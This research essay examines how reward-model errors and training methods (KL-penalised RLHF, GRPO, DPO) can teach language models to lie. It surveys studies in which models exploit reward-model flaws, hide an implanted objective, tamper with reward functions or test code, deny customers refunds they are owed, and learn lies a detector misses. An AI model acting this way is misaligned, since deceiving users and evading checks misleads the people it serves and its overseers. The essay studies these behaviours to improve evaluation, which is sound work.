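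When reward errors have heavy tails, an evaluator can't assume that the KL penalty will keep the policy away from extreme errors the evaluator hasn't seen. If errors exceed t with probability 1/t², the original policy writes an answer overrated by more than 10,000 points once in 100 million attempts. A policy that does so once in 1,000 attempts raises its average reward by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.01. A policy that writes answers overrated by more than a million points once in 100,000 attempts also gains at least 10, at a divergence of only 0.00015. If the errors are instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 takes a divergence of at least 50.

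Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they tested on random text and text from a language model. They add that light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them. Their theorem that optimisation can make answers arbitrarily useful when errors are light-tailed also assumes that errors are independent of an answer's true quality. They think this assumption is probably false in practice.

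Later work, however, shows that a light tail measured before training may not stay light. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But heavier tails appeared when they trained a policy to exploit a reward model using the same kind of unreadable text as in the gibberish study. Under the KL penalty, the reward kept rising while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell. Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalises making a rare answer much more likely, reduced the extremes and kept the two scores closer together.

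The tail itself is hard to measure. Zhou compared the toxicity scores of a model's answers with and without a small disturbance to its input. An index of tail weight differed by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, which looked like a substantial effect, but by only 0.009 with 30,000. Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 also produced apparent heavy tails, which disappeared when Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale. A third false result appeared at only one of five thresholds for what counts as extreme. Zhou recommends fixing the sample size in advance and showing the estimate at a range of thresholds, and calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 takes at least 31,400 prompts per condition.

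A single index may not suit every prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes a method that estimates a separate index for each prompt from the highest-scoring sampled answers, and uses it to set how much to rely on the reward when choosing among the sampled answers. Pooling the gains from all prompts could hide a few prompts where extreme rewards are much more likely.

### Reporting epsilon

A trustworthy report would describe its figure as the largest gain found, not as epsilon, unless there is a certificate. It would name the reward model, the policy version and the questions, and explain how the evaluator established the policy's beliefs. It would also print the honest answer and the lie that outscored it, so that readers can judge whether each is labeled correctly.

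Suppose an evaluator tests 500 questions and finds a largest gain of 1.4 points, or 0.7 standard deviations of the policy's ordinary rewards. The evaluator would report that this figure comes from fresh scores, and give its confidence interval and the higher figure from before rescoring. They would also report how many scores per question each side of the search used (10,000, for example), how both sides improved with more search effort, how many answers they discarded as unclear, and how often the model refused to lie.

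Evaluators should report the results of the checks beside the estimate. If the search found 19 of 20 planted gains of 2 points but only 8 of 20 planted gains of 0.5, an estimate near zero would be weak evidence against small gains. Evaluators should also report what the procedure estimated when the true gain was zero, what a second search method found, and when in training they last measured the gain. Any forecast for a larger number of prompts should appear as a separate figure, with the assumed shape of the tail and the number of extreme values it is based on.

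## How large a gain must be to change a trained model

Training can teach a policy to misreport even when epsilon is small. Economists tolerate a small epsilon partly because people seldom bother to lie for a small benefit, but a training algorithm can make thousands of small updates toward misreporting. A developer who rules out misreporting on the basis of a small epsilon assumes that a policy responds to a gain in proportion to its size and that the largest gain is the one that matters. Neither assumption holds in general, and when they fail, epsilon can understate or overstate the risk.

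### Training with a penalty on change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Let π₀(y) be the starting policy's probability of writing answer y, and π(y) the trained policy's. The quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The second sum is the KL divergence, and β is the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of where the maximum lies. Putting slightly more probability on answer y changes the total at the rate

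r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β

At the maximum this rate is the same for every answer, because otherwise moving probability from an answer with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would increase the total. It follows that

π(y) = constant × π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing this formula for a misreport s by the same formula for the truthful answer t removes the constant:

π(s)/π(t) = π₀(s)/π₀(t) × exp(gain/β)

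So training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the misreport against the truth by exp(gain/β). The table shows the effect on a policy that initially lies in 1% of its answers and otherwise tells the truth. The right-hand column uses β = 0.04, the default in a popular software library for this kind of training.

| Gain | Odds multiplied by (β = 0.1) | Final share of lies (β = 0.1) | Final share of lies (β = 0.04) |
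|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.65 | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 148 | 60% | 99.96% |
| 1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | over 99.99% |

When the gain is well below β, the response is roughly proportionate to the gain and the argument from a small epsilon works. That argument quickly fails as the gain rises above β. With β at 0.1, raising the gain from 0.05 to 0.5 makes the multiplier 90 times larger. At a gain of 0.5, the lie becomes the policy's usual answer, even though only 62 percent of labellers would be expected to prefer it.

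Whether an epsilon of 0.05 is small or large therefore depends on β. Any positive gain also raises the odds of misreporting at least slightly, so there is no threshold below which the model stays honest, unlike in economic models where lying carries a penalty.

As β shrinks, smaller gains are enough to change the trained model. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generators whose argument applies equally to text, shows that as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the single output with the highest reward, however small its lead. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this pressure towards a single output, which the KL penalty only counteracts, to maximising expected reward.

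Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. Suppose a developer makes every difference in reward ten times smaller, including every gain from lying. The policy then moves less, the divergence falls below its target, and the adjustment lowers β until the policy has moved as far as before. The final share of lies is the same, although epsilon is a tenth of what it was. In such a run, the share of lies depends on how large the gain from lying is relative to the other differences in reward that affect the policy.

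### Dividing rewards by their spread

Some training methods remove the size of the gain altogether. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a common method for training models to reason, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. Each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is

(reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

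Suppose a group contains seven honest answers that each score 3.00 and one lie that scores 3.01. The lie's advantage is 2.65. It would also be 2.65 if the lie scored 13.00, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the gain. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, this division leaves only the sign of the difference between the two rewards.

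With groups of two, the average push towards a lie depends on how often the lie outscores an honest answer, not by how much. Win rates are therefore a better guide to this kind of training than epsilon, though they provide little information about epsilon itself.

In larger groups, a lie's advantage still partly reflects the size of its gain if the honest answers have different scores. When those scores vary by about a point, a lie that scores 0.01 above their average has an advantage of only about 0.01. But if training makes the honest answers more alike, so that their scores vary by only 0.1, the same lie has about ten times the advantage.

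Dividing by the standard deviation also favours rare successes. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that a group split seven to one has a smaller standard deviation than an evenly split group, so the division enlarges its advantages more. For rewards of 0 or 1 and very large groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the result as maximising 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. Its slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is about 10 when p is 1 percent and 2 when p is 50 percent. If a lie is the only way to earn the reward and the policy tells it once in a hundred answers, the push towards lying is about ten times stronger than it would be without the division.

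GRPO also has a KL penalty, but it doesn't lead to the exponential rule. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) works out where the policy stops changing. With A for an answer's advantage, the rule in large groups is

π(y) = π₀(y) / (1 − A/β)

In the simplest case, there is one lie and one honest answer. The lie's advantage is √((1 − p)/p), where p is the lie's current probability, so the advantage doesn't depend on the size of the gain. If the lie starts at a probability of 1 percent and β is 0.1, solving the equation gives a final probability of 99 percent for any gain above zero. Under the exponential rule, a gain of 0.05 would raise the same lie's probability to 1.6 percent.

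This is an extreme case, because real prompts have many honest answers with different scores. Still, calculations like this can predict real training. *When Rewards Depend on the Group* used one to forecast how a nine-billion-parameter model would divide its answers under a reward with a diversity bonus, and the trained models came within 0.01 of the forecast for groups of four and eight.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed dropping the divisions by the standard deviation and by the length of each answer, mainly to reduce bias in training on mathematics problems. The resulting method is called Dr. GRPO. Dropping the standard deviation also means that the size of epsilon affects the advantage again. In the group of eight, the lie that scores 3.01 gets an advantage of 0.00875 and the one that scores 13.00 gets 8.75. An older method, RLOO, compares each answer with the average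 of the others, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that its advantages are the same as Dr. GRPO's apart from a constant factor. A developer would also have to replace GRPO's usual penalty with the KL divergence itself to recover the exponential rule in full.

An epsilon measured in reward points can be informative for one training run and nearly meaningless for another with the same reward model. For GRPO, the evaluator would do better to report gains in standard deviations of the scores within a group and measure them again as the policy changes.

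### Lies that training never samples

At the optimum of the penalised objective, a lie's initial rarity gives little protection against it. With β at 0.1, a lie that starts at 1 percent needs a gain of 0.46 to become as common as the truth, and one that starts at one in a million needs 1.38, only three times as much. Because probability grows exponentially with reward, the lies with the largest gains soon outweigh the rest, which seems to support using the largest gain as the measure.

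Training cannot reinforce a lie until it appears in a sampled answer, whether the gain is 0.1 or 100, because the lie's reward does not enter any update before then. The lie's probability may still change, because updating a neural network on one answer also changes the probabilities of others.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes this point about reinforcement learning in general. Turner argues that reward is better understood as a reinforcement schedule, a signal that makes some behaviours more likely in some situations, than as the goal of a trained agent, which is how researchers often describe it. Theorems that guarantee an agent will converge on the highest reward assume that the agent explores thoroughly enough to find that reward. Turner gives the example of a drug on the other side of the world. An algorithm that satisfied the theorems' assumptions would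 eventually send the agent there to take it, but a person who never tries the drug never gets the reinforcement.

Turner does not deny that training selects for high reward, but argues that this selection favours anything that accompanied reward in training. An agent rewarded for putting away rubbish may therefore come to pursue tidiness without pursuing the reward signal at all. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly pursue other things. A later note limits the argument to policy gradient methods.

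Several alignment researchers disputed how widely the argument applies. Paul Christiano replied that a policy that chooses whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task, so gradient descent will usually select it over time. He thought incomplete exploration would prevent this only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. Steven Byrnes answered that the two might match in the first few examples, so an agent could come to favour completing the task and, once capable enough, avoid exploring cases where they differ. Richard Ngo added that exploration can be incomplete even if the agent doesn't choose to avoid those cases.

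Lukas Finnveden's reply comes closest to addressing the case of a small epsilon. A policy may never encounter the difference between reward and honest work if it appears only in rare, extreme situations. But if the two differ slightly almost everywhere, as they probably do under human feedback, a policy can almost always get slightly more reward by working out what the rater will like. Suppose lying gains 0.05 on every prompt with one reward model, and 5 on one prompt in a thousand with another. The second has an epsilon 100 times larger, but a policy that always lies gains ten times as much on average with the first, which also reinforces lying on every prompt. Byrnes pointed out that other pressures in training could still favour a policy with slightly lower reward.

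In a follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking*, Turner stands by the main claims, noting that Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials after training intended to encourage tampering. But Turner now accepts that training could reinforce reasoning about reward from the start, because language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, which the 2022 argument did not take into account. One reply argues that models such as OpenAI's o3 already do novel things that training never explicitly rewarded, including tampering with test code, when these fit the model's idea of solving the task.

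### A reward table that most models failed to learn

Training may not produce the behaviour with the highest reward, even when a lie is easy to find and brings a large gain. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) trained models on a game whose rewards are fully known. The model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and someone who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model gains 1 for telling an ally the truth and loses 1 for lying. It gains 1.5 for lying to a rival and loses 2 for telling the truth. In the harder version, the model replies with one of two letters, and the code linking letters to bits changes every time.

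Lying to a rival therefore earns 3.5 more than telling the truth, while lying to an ally earns 2 less. The table shows what four policies earn on average when allies and rivals are equally common. It also shows which model families ended up with each policy in the harder version under the original training settings.

| Policy | Average reward | Models that ended there |
|---|---|---|
| Always tell the truth | −0.50 | None |
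| Always lie | 0.25 | Qwen-14B |
| Tell allies the truth, give rivals the same bit every time | 0.375 | Llama-8B, Mistral-7B |
| Tell allies the truth, lie to rivals | 1.25 | Gemma-9B |

Only one of the four model families learned the best policy. Llama and Mistral gave rivals a false answer only about half the time, because the bit they always named was wrong in about half of the trials. Qwen went from always telling the truth to always lying, even to allies, where each lie lost it 2 points. Knowing which prompts made lying earn more reward would not have been enough to predict that Qwen would lie to allies.

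Rarity alone is an unlikely explanation, because with only two possible letters, training probably sampled many profitable lies. It was harder to learn a rule that combined the bit, the code and the asker's identity, and easier rules earned part of the reward.

Jayabahu then gave Qwen a symmetric table, which paid 1 for lying to a rival or telling an ally the truth, and −2 for doing the opposite. The gain from lying to a rival fell from 3.5 to 3, but always lying now earned −0.50 instead of 0.25. Qwen lied to rivals in 99.6 percent of trials and told allies the truth in 99.4 percent. Its deception was more selective and more profitable, although epsilon was smaller. Llama-8B also learned to lie to every rival when Jayabahu kept the original rewards but used a larger step size and batch size.

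These runs don't establish why the first attempts failed, and Jayabahu notes that those attempts failed in different ways. The game is also simple, with one-letter answers and a prompt that states the truth. In a variant where the models had to infer the bit, none of three attempts at reinforcement learning produced a policy that treated allies and rivals differently. The results do show that the same reward can teach different amounts of lying depending on the model and the training settings, neither of which is used to calculate epsilon.

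### Agents rewarded for denying refunds

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) studied more realistic lies. A language model plays a customer-service agent whose employer wants to avoid giving customers what they are owed. In one case, the customer is owed a refund to a bank card, but the company wants to give store credit instead. The model is first asked a neutral question to check that it knows what the customer is owed. It then gets a private instruction to avoid paying, which doesn't mention lying. Another model judges whether the agent makes a false claim.

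Llama-3.1-8B already lied in about half of these dialogues. The researchers trained it with several rewards and methods, including DPO, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse responses. They then tested it on new cases.

| What the training rewarded | Method | Change in lying, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's preferred outcome | Imitating the best dialogues | +1 | −8 to +9 |
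| The company's preferred outcome | DPO | 0 | −8 to +8 |
| The company's preferred outcome | GRPO | +2 | −6 to +10 |
| Lying, as flagged by the judge | Imitating the best dialogues | +5 | −4 to +13 |
| Lying, as flagged by the judge | DPO | +8 | −1 to +15 |
| The outcome the customer was owed | Imitating the best dialogues | −11 | −18 to −3 |

None of the rewards for the company's side clearly increased lying, while rewarding the owed outcome reduced it from 51 to 40 percent. One likely reason is that only 10 percent of dialogues ended with the company's preferred outcome before training, compared with 49 percent that ended with the owed one. The GRPO runs sampled four dialogues per prompt. At a success rate of 10 percent, about two thirds of these groups would contain no success, and a group whose dialogues all earn the same reward provides no training signal. The average reward during those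 runs was somewhat higher than 10 percent, at about 18 to 23 percent.

The null results are weak evidence that such rewards are safe. GRPO ran for only 50 steps, each configuration had two training runs, and the researchers did not tune the settings. They warn against concluding that other training could not increase lying. The intervals don't rule out increases of 8 to 15 points. The study also didn't measure how much more reward a lying agent earned than an honest one. The agent already lied far more often than it got the company's outcome, so under the first reward, many lies must have earned nothing.

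Training also made the model's lies succeed more often, which the frequency of lying doesn't measure. In dialogues without the company's incentive, the share of lies that succeeded rose from 41 percent to 76 or 77 percent after the model imitated dialogues selected by the judge's lie labels. The share rose whether the training favoured lying or honesty, so the researchers attribute the rise to the dialogues themselves rather than to the direction of the reward.

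The models in the benchmark also differed in how often they lied before further training. Under the company's incentive, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of the dialogues, while GPT-5.5 never did. By the exponential rule with β at 0.1, a gain of 0.5 would raise a policy's lying rate from 50 percent to 99 percent, but would raise a rate of one in 10,000 answers to only 1.5 percent.

### Flaws that a model has read about

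In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues give evaluators the strongest reason not to ignore a lie that the policy never tells. They wanted a model with a known hidden objective so that teams of auditors could practise finding it. They first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents, such as news articles and paper abstracts, that described 52 flaws in reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish, and lower scores to health advice that tells the user to see a doctor.

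Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had those flaws. They held back the other five and removed imitation examples in which any of the five could have come up. The trained model also exploited the held-back flaws far more often than before, although training had never rewarded it for doing so. It had learned from text which behaviors reward models score highly, and training on the 47 flaws taught it to produce such behaviors in general.

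The full effect required both reading about the flaws and the later training. After the documents alone, the model exploited the flaws about as often as the original Claude 3.5 Haiku did, and versions that skipped the documents showed much less of this behaviour. Marks and colleagues also found that the model could learn the general habit without the imitation stage, but that this stage helped ensure the model tried the relevant behaviours during reinforcement learning. Exploration still mattered, though the model did not have to explore each flaw separately.

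The same thing happened with flaws that appeared only in the model's prompt. Marks and colleagues showed the model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered preference of reward models, and asked about a different article. The trained model's answers often followed this preference, more so than when the article attributed it to others, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers.

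Most of the 52 flaws concern style, and exploiting them isn't lying. But leaving out advice to see a doctor can mislead, and one of the 47 was plainly about honesty. According to the documents, reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour. The trained model generally concealed its objective when questioned, but it had been directly trained to do so.

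A replication suggests that the effect depends on the training method. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, used the same documents with Llama 3.3 70B. After DPO, the model exploited held-back flaws more often. After imitation alone, it exploited them less often than before, perhaps because some training examples contained answers that did not exploit a held-back flaw when they could have. For flaws described only in the prompt, exploitation rose by 11 percentage points in the Claude model but only slightly in the Llama model, where the increase could be due to chance.

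Both experiments made the connection unusually easy to learn by using documents that stated the flaws outright and dozens of rewarded examples. But real models are also trained on text about real reward models, including published research that describes how these give higher scores to confident answers, invented details and agreement with the user. A policy that has learned to exploit some of these flaws could try the others without first finding them by chance.

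### Maximum gain and reachable gain

Epsilon can depend on a misreport that no training run would produce. The reachable gain is more useful for predicting what training will do. It is the largest gain among misreports that the policy has a realistic chance of writing during training.

Suppose a reward model overrates two lies. The first gains 5 points and appears in one of every billion answers the policy writes, while the second gains 0.3 points and appears in 2 percent of them. Epsilon is 5 because of the first lie, which would make up almost all answers at the optimum with β at 0.1. But a run that samples a million answers has only about a 0.1 percent chance of including that lie, if its probability stays the same. The run would include the second lie about 20,000 times, so the reachable gain is probably 0.3. If the second lie were the only one available, it would make up 29 percent of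 answers at the optimum.

Whether training can reach a large gain depends on the policy's starting point and on whether the smaller steps toward that gain also raise the reward. A rare lie might combine an invented study, an invented author and an invented quotation, each of which the policy produces independently once in a thousand answers. If each invention raises the reward by itself, training can make the first common, then the second, then the third, until the policy can readily produce all three together. If only the full combination raises the reward, training has nothing to reinforce until all three appear in the same answer, which at the starting rates happens once in a billion answers.

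The search described earlier, which starts from a model instructed to lie, looks for the maximum gain. To estimate the reachable gain, an evaluator could sample from the policy being trained, with the training prompts and settings, and draw about as many answers as the run will. Repeating this at intervals would catch lies that earlier updates had made more common. GRPO already produces a group of answers to each prompt, so a developer could check each group for lies that outscore its honest answers.

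Sampling would still miss flaws that a policy has only read about. An evaluator could test for these by putting a description of a known flaw in the prompt, as Marks and colleagues did, and checking whether the policy starts exploiting it. If it does, the evaluator can no longer rely on the one-in-a-billion estimate for the 5-point lie, because a single article about that flaw could make the lie common enough for training to reinforce.

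## A reward that pays for undetected lies

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) chose how much reward a lie should get, which nobody knows in advance for most reward models. Their simulated judges assign 2 to a lie that a lie detector misses, 1 to the truth and −1 to a lie that the detector catches. Cundy and Gleave fitted a reward model to the judges' choices and trained a policy against it. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), repeats the experiment with models of up to 405 billion parameters. In both papers, readers can compare the researchers' chosen gain from misreporting with what the reward model learned and how often the policy lied.

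### Two judges and a detector

The rewards model a way to save money on expert review. Cundy says in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that checking one long coding transcript closely for deception could cost thousands of dollars. The developer therefore sends an answer to an expert only if the detector flags it, and a cheap judge scores the rest. The expert recognises lies and marks them down, but the cheap judge is assumed to score them higher than honest answers, because a model that is free to lie can claim to have solved problems it can't solve.

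The data come from DolusChat, a set of 65,000 examples that Cundy and Gleave generated with commercial language models. Each example has a prompt containing several facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, according to a farm's log, new irrigation units raised efficiency by 10 percent, though their manufacturer had projected 40 percent. When a colleague asks about the improvement, the truthful answer is about 10 percent and the deceptive one is almost 50. Because the truth is in the prompt, there is much less doubt than usual about what the policy believes.

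Both papers follow the same steps:

1. Train the detector on 5 percent of the examples. It is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and estimates the probability that an answer is a lie. The developer chooses the threshold for flagging an answer. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers.
2. Simulate the judges' choices on most of the remaining examples, using the Bradley-Terry formula. An undetected lie beats the truth 73 percent of the time and a detected lie 12 percent of the time. (The earlier paper prints 5 percent for the second figure, but its payments imply 12.)
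3. Train the model to imitate the chosen answers, which produces the starting policy.
4. Fit a reward model to the choices.
5. Train the policy against the reward model, with a penalty or limit on how far it moves from its starting point.
6. Have GPT-4o judge whether the policy's answers to new prompts are deceptive.

The detector affects training only through the choices in step 2. The reward model isn't given the detector's scores, so it has to learn from those choices which lies the judges rewarded too highly.

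### Whether lying pays

Let t be the detection rate, the share of the dataset's lies that the detector catches. A lie drawn at random earns −1 with probability t and 2 otherwise, while the truth earns 1:

Average gain = [2(1 − t) − t] − 1 = 1 − 3t

The average gain from lying is zero when the detector catches a third of lies and negative when it catches more. At t = 0.6, the average gain is −0.8, so lying appears to be a bad strategy.

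But a policy can choose its lies rather than draw them at random. The detector gives the same answer the same score every time, so a lie that passes once will always pass. Telling that lie gains the policy 2 − 1 = 1, whether t is 0.6 or 0.99. Epsilon for the intended reward is therefore 1 as long as a single lie passes. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that their method leaves the incentive to lie in place.

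The average and the maximum have opposite signs, and neither reliably predicts the outcome. The table shows three policies that Cundy and Gleave trained from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested on 100 prompts.

| Detection rate | Training method | Average gain | Largest gain | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | GRPO | −0.71 | +1 | 93% |
| 82% | DPO | −1.46 | +1 | 15% |
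| 95% | GRPO | −1.85 | +1 | 8% |

The average gain predicts that the first policy would be honest, but it lied almost every time. The third policy rarely lied, even though lying would be expected from its maximum gain. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the average also failed in a variant that trained on the models' own answers. A 70-billion-parameter policy deceived on 78 percent of prompts at a detection rate of 60 percent, where the average gain is −0.8.

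The two figures differ because the detector is predictable. If the developer instead sent a random share t of answers to the expert, no lie would be certain to avoid review. Every lie would then gain 1 − 3t on average, and epsilon would be zero once the expert saw a third of the answers. In the earlier example of false claims with citations, lying similarly gained much less from a judge's random mistakes than from predictable ones.

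Random checks are expensive, though. Cundy and Gleave consider 120,000 answers, a tenth of them lies. Training a small detector and reviewing everything it flags would take 18,000 expert reviews and catch 80 percent of the lies, for an average gain from lying of −1.4. Spending the same 18,000 reviews at random would catch only 15 percent, and the average gain would be 0.55, which would also be epsilon. The detector therefore makes the average gain much lower than random checks do, but it makes the largest gain higher.

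The detection rate also depends on which lies the developer counts. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected answers that their models wrote without being told to deceive and that a language model judged deceptive. The detector flagged only 9 percent of these answers from the eight-billion-parameter model and 2 percent from the 70-billion-parameter model. At those rates, even the average gain is positive, at 0.73 and 0.94. The samples were small (271 and 122 answers), and several of the missed answers disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful ones did, so some may hardly count as lies.

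### What the reward model learned

The gain of 1 is the payment behind the labels, and a reward model fitted to those labels may learn a different one. Suppose it can tell lies from the truth but can't tell which lies the detector missed. At a detection rate of 60 percent, lies win

0.4 × 73% + 0.6 × 12% ≈ 36%

of the comparisons. The difference in reward that predicts a 36 percent win rate is −0.56, so this reward model would make every lie a losing one. To pay for undetected lies, it has to learn to separate them from detected ones, and a good detector leaves few examples to learn from. Cundy and Gleave had 58,500 pairs for this stage. The lie is undetected in about 23,400 of them at a detection rate of 60 percent, but in only about 585 at 99 percent.

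To study this step, they trained a second kind of reward model directly on the payments instead of on the judges' choices. It recognised about 55 percent of undetected lies at a detection rate of 70 percent, about 35 percent at 88 percent, and almost none close to 100 percent. Policies trained against this model generally lied more than those trained against the ordinary one, because the intended reward itself pays for undetected lies and this model learned that reward more accurately.

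Recognition does not fully explain how often the policy lies. When the detection rate rose from 70 to 88 percent, the policy's rate of lying fell from about 90 to about 25 percent, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's modest improvement alone could explain such a large drop. However, as the exponential rule showed, a small change in reward can produce a much larger change in a policy's behavior.

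Lying also depended on the training settings. With GRPO and a detection rate of about 70 percent, a strong KL penalty reduced lying towards zero, but when the penalty's coefficient β was below 0.05, about 90 percent of the answers were undetected lies. At a detection rate of about 91 percent, changing β had much less effect. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model had not learned from the few undetected lies in its data, which would leave little lying for the penalty to prevent.

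DPO produced fewer lies than GRPO at the same detection rates, and its lying rate rose gradually as detection got worse. GRPO can quickly reinforce the policy's own lies when they score well, while DPO learns from one fixed pair per prompt and gets no such feedback.

### How often a lie outscores the truth

Hollinsworth and colleagues measured the ordinary reward model's preference for lies as the probability that it scores an undetected lie above an honest answer. They drew the two answers independently from examples kept out of training. A value of 0.5 means no overall preference.

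Hollinsworth and colleagues' measure is a win rate, so it does not reflect the size of the gain. If a reward model scores every undetected lie 0.01 above every honest answer, the measure is 1, although epsilon is only 0.01. If the model scores 90 percent of those lies below every honest answer and the other 10 percent five points above the best honest answer, the measure is 0.1, although epsilon is 5.

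Because the draws are independent, the lie and the honest answer also usually come from different prompts, so the difference between their scores is not a gain from misreporting. Comparison data don't determine the overall level of reward on each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, and differences in that level can change the measure. Suppose the lie scores 1 and the honest answer 0 on one prompt, and the lie scores 11 and the honest answer 10 on another. Lying raises the score by 1 on both prompts, but the first lie scores lower than the second honest answer, so the measure is 0.75 instead of 1. Hollinsworth and colleagues included a small penalty in training to keep rewards centred on zero, which should limit these differences.

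To make runs comparable, Hollinsworth and colleagues always count a lie as undetected if the detector's estimated probability of deception is below 99.9 percent, even when the judges' labels used a lower threshold. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the 99.9 percent threshold caught about 80 percent of lies. If it did the same here, it would miss 20 lies in every 100, while a detector set to catch 99 percent would miss only one. The labels would have given −1 to 19 of the 20 "undetected" lies. At high detection rates, the measure therefore provides little information about whether the reward model gives too much reward to the few lies the detector missed when the labels were made.

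Even so, the measure tracked the policies' behaviour fairly well. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared runs of the same model at different detection rates, and correlated the measure with the share of the policy's answers that were undetected lies. The correlation was between 0.73 and 0.94 for Qwen models and between 0.52 and 0.87 for Llama models. This may be because they trained with a variant of GRPO, which can respond more to how often a lie outscores an honest answer than to the size of the margin.

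### The starting policy

The detection rate affects both the reward model and the answers that the starting policy learns to imitate, so the correlation doesn't show that the reward model caused all of the lying. At a detection rate of 70 percent, lies make up about 30 percent of the chosen answers. In one set of tests on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the original model deceived on 30 percent of prompts, the starting policy on 47 percent and the final policy on 74 percent. More than a third of the increase came before the policy received any reward.

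Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the final policy's undetected deception from the reward model's preference for lies and the starting policy's rate of undetected deception. They fitted it separately to 14 sets of experiments, with both predictors on a common scale. In every set, higher values of either predictor were associated with more undetected deception. The two effects were not significantly different in 12 sets, and the reward model's effect was clearly larger in the other two.

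This is weak evidence that the starting policy matters about as much as the reward model. Some sets contained fewer than ten runs, too few to detect a moderate difference between the effects. The analysis is also observational, so another factor, such as model size, could affect both quantities and the outcome.

### Why larger models deceived less

The main result is that undetected deception fell with model size. At a detection rate of 99 percent, it fell from 34 percent with the one-billion-parameter Llama model to 14 percent with the 405-billion one. The intended payment for an undetected lie was the same throughout, so epsilon for the intended reward would not have predicted any change. The downward trend was robust for Llama at detection rates of 80 percent and above. At lower rates it was weaker and depended on the largest model, which Hollinsworth and colleagues had the resources to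 train only once at each rate. Qwen showed no significant trend at detection rates of 70 percent or below.

The larger Llama policies deceived less, but the result could easily have gone the other way. In a summary of the work, Hollinsworth and colleagues explain that larger models make better detectors, but that larger reward models can also learn more about a fallible judge's blind spots, and larger policies can exploit them more effectively. Larger reward models did prefer undetected lies more strongly than smaller ones at detection rates of 80 percent or less.

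Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that deception fell with model size because the larger starting policies were more honest. Training held every policy to about the same KL divergence from its starting point, so a policy that began with fewer lies tended to end with fewer, even when the reward model favoured lying. They also suggest that larger models learn more from the same number of examples. At the 99 percent detection rate, where deception fell from 34 to 14 percent, the reward models' preference for lies showed no significant trend with size, so the starting policies are a more likely cause than any improvement in the reward.

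Some of the difference may also reflect competence. Before any of this training, GPT-4o judged about 80 percent of the smallest models' answers deceptive, compared with less than 20 percent for the largest. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that small models tend to make up content that isn't in the prompt. GPT-4o can label such an answer deceptive even if the model lost track of the facts, so the decline with size may partly reflect fewer mistakes.

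### Removing the expert

Both papers also test a cheaper version that drops the expert and pays −1 for every flagged answer, honest or not. If the detector wrongly flags a share f of honest answers, the truth earns 1 − 2f on average, and the average gain from lying becomes

(2 − 3t) − (1 − 2f) = 1 − 3t + 2f

The largest gain depends on the truthful baseline. It is still 1 if the policy can find an honest answer that the detector doesn't flag, but it rises to 3 on any prompt where the detector flags every honest answer.

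Cundy and Gleave found early signs that deception increased again when the detection rate rose above 90 percent and false alarms became common. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not reproduce this. Their cheaper version led to about as much undetected deception as the full one, even in a test where the detector flagged roughly half of the honest answers from an eight-billion-parameter model. In that test, the average gain at a 99 percent detection rate would still have been −0.97.

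False alarms are a bigger problem for the version with an expert, because the expert has to review each one. A detector trained on DolusChat and set to catch 90 percent of lies flagged 0.3 percent of honest Llama answers and 1.9 percent of honest Qwen answers. According to the summary, detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7 to 14 percent for Llama and 43 to 67 percent for Qwen. At the upper end, the developer would pay an expert to review most honest answers.

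### How far the results extend

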